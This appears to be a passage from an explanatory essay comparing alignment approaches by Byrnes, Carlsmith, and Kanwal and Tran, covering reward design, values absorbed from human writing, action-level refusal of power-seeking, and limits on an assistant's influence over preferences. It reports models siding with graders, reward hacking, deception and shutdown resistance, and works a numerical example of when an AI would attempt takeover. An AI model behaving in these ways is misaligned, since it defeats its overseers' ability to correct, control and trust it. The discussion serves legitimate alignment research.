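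This objection is most convincing for a learner that starts with no concept of honesty. Before a language model receives any reward, it has been trained on text about the difference between being honest and appearing honest, so its trainers can ask for honest reasoning and reward it. But that text also covers graders and how to please them. In experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 increasingly sided with its grader during reinforcement learning, so early knowledge of human concepts doesn't guarantee that reward will reinforce the right ones.

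Engineers would also have to decide when to stop updating the AI's sense of what is good. Suppose human judges teach an AI to feel that some statements are honest and others aren't. If they keep teaching it after its arguments become too hard for them to follow, they will start rewarding whatever convinces them. If they stop, the AI's old sense of honesty may not fit the new ideas it develops. Byrnes finds both options unattractive but leans towards continuing, partly because human societies already work that way.

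He also thinks shard theory doesn't satisfactorily explain why people aren't ruthless. On his account, kindness depends on a reward function that responds to thoughts about other people, and simpler rewards could not replace it, however they were timed. If he is right, careful training with an ordinary reward function would produce an AI that behaves well only when watched.

### Absorbing values from human writing

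Today's language models copy almost nothing of the brain's reward system. They first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then reinforce the behaviour they want. Sometimes another model scores the answers against written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for its models. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* thinks many of the questions about designing such rewards also apply to a brain-like AI, even though the reward signals come from very different sources.

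The gap between knowing and caring is narrower for an imitator than for a person. A person can predict what a rude colleague will say next without saying it, but a language model writes what it predicts. If it predicts that a kind adviser would warn the reader about a risk, it gives the warning. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says it is profoundly different from the way people imitate each other. He accepts that language models behave to some extent as if they had approval reward, and attributes this to their imitating people who have it. Imitation can also reproduce cruelty, because people have written plenty of cruel text, so later training has to select among the characters a model could imitate.

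The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the best argument for relying on human writing. Natural selection could not make people aim at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what "helpful" and "honest" mean early in training, so these concepts are more likely to shape its motivations.

Carlsmith finds some support in how current models behave. Training on fairly basic human feedback has produced good behaviour that extends reasonably well, though imperfectly, to situations unlike those in training. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons a person would recognize, such as finishing a task or avoiding harm. He objects to treating such incidents as evidence that alignment is hard without also counting the many times models behave well. But he concedes that some of the model reasoning Apollo Research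 and OpenAI recorded in their work on scheming seems creepy and alien.

Byrnes replies that the success depends on imitation and will not carry over to a brain-like AI, which would learn mainly by reinforcement and never stop learning. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 partly support this, because even models trained on a set of principles could learn from reward to violate them. But instructions could partly stop reward hacking from leading to wider bad behaviour, so text also affected what models learned from reinforcement. The versions of o3 that sided with their grader had not received safety training, so they don't show how well such training would hold up.

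These experiments can't show whether human-like values could arise without human drives, because the people who wrote the training text had those drives. The human process still took place, but in the writers rather than in the models. The models show that a new learner needn't repeat the process if it can imitate the results. An infant can't learn that way, and neither could an AI that learned everything from scratch. A more relevant experiment would train two groups of simple agents from scratch, one with a reward for sympathy and one without, and then give both groups more power over others than they had in training.

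### Do safe motivations have to be human-like?

Carlsmith also questions the idea that an AI's motivations must resemble human ones. He is replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange drives, and that powerful AIs acting on those drives would be catastrophic. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange, and he grants that if an AI optimized the whole future for slightly wrong values, the result could be worthless to people. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that the values of such AIs don't need to be as accurate.

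The refusal he has in mind is about actions, not outcomes. Someone with a rule against lying asks whether a statement would be a lie, and if it would, they refuse to say it, even if refusing leads them to tell five lies later. An AI could apply a similar rule to options for seizing power, even while pursuing long-term results that somebody had asked for.

Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second AI is still safe if the two concepts also match in the dangerous situations it meets, so where an AI's concept differs from ours matters more than how much it differs. For example, it would hardly matter if schmonesty permitted bluffing at chess, but it could be disastrous if schmonesty permitted lying to avoid shutdown.

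Carlsmith compares rejecting dangerous options to recognizing cats in photographs. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, yet they are reliable enough for many uses. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a much more accurate concept of a cat, because the search would exploit any flaw in it. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting dangerous options is more like recognizing a cat. This seems right for an AI that merely filters its options, but less so for one that searches hard for plans that pass the filter. An AI that will not lie but strongly pursues some result may find a way to seize power without lying. Carlsmith calls this one of the biggest problems for his approach, and he would address it partly by limiting what the AI can do.

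A calculation shows why those limits matter. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10, a failed one at −20 and its best permitted option at 6, and that its dislike of seizing power subtracts 3 from the value of any attempt. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, attempting it is worth 5 − 10 − 3 = −8, so the AI takes the permitted option. If the chance is 99% and the AI's motivations are the same, the attempt is worth 9.9 − 0.2 − 3 = 6.7, which is more than 6, so the AI tries to take over.

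Human-like values might not prevent an AI takeover. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting takeover applies even to an AI with perfect long-term values, since it could do more good with more power. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI that cared too much about the future would escape control to protect that future. Successfully copying the human process could therefore still produce a well-meaning AI that nobody could stop.

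Carlsmith's argument is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help researchers make later ones safe. He thinks relying on strange motivations in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. Human-like motivations would still have an advantage in those smarter AIs, because people could better predict how an AI would apply them in a new situation.

### Values that keep changing

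Inferring the values from the process also assumes that the process finishes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that it doesn't. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. All of these change with age and circumstances, and people partly construct them by acting and using tools. For example, after a difficult choice, people often come to like the option they chose more.

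AI systems already take part in the learning process that forms people's values. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what the site showed people altered the emotions they expressed. If an assistant helps form the preferences it is supposed to satisfy, satisfying them isn't enough to show that it serves the person well.

They therefore treat alignment as a problem of control. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs are part of the state of the world, which the AI's actions change. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate, under several constraints. It must not create too much conflict between the layers or make the person's factual beliefs less accurate. The person should endorse the results when looking back, and when the AI is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

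Endorsement alone would be a weak safeguard, because a manipulative AI could change people until they endorsed the manipulation. Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit the AI's influence. At each step, they measure how far the person's expected preferences with the AI are from those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They set one limit on the distance at any single step and another on the sum of the distances.

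Suppose a person's desire for cake would stay at 0.5 without an assistant but rises to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 over three weeks with one. The distances from 0.5 are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which sum to 0.30. If the limits are 0.2 on each distance and 0.25 on the sum, the assistant breaks only the limit on the sum.

The same limit could rule out help that the person wants. If an assistant permanently lowered the desire for cake by 0.05, the sum would pass 0.25 in the sixth week, even if the person welcomed the change. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge the related problem that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They suggest that a human tutor might be a better baseline in education. They also discuss an earlier, stricter proposal that an AI should act only in ways at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of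 preferences the person might have. This rule would probably often lead the AI to do nothing.

Copying a human childhood would not remove the need for such limits. The AI's values could still change, and it would still influence everyone it dealt with. Byrnes faces a similar choice about whether to lock in any of the AI's own values. Locking in a value such as the wrongness of torture could prevent moral progress, and might fail as the AI's understanding changed. But if nothing is locked in, nobody can predict what the AI will eventually want. He leans towards leaving the values open and trusting the AI to protect the ones it considers important. That trust would be reasonable only if earlier training had made the AI care about the right things.
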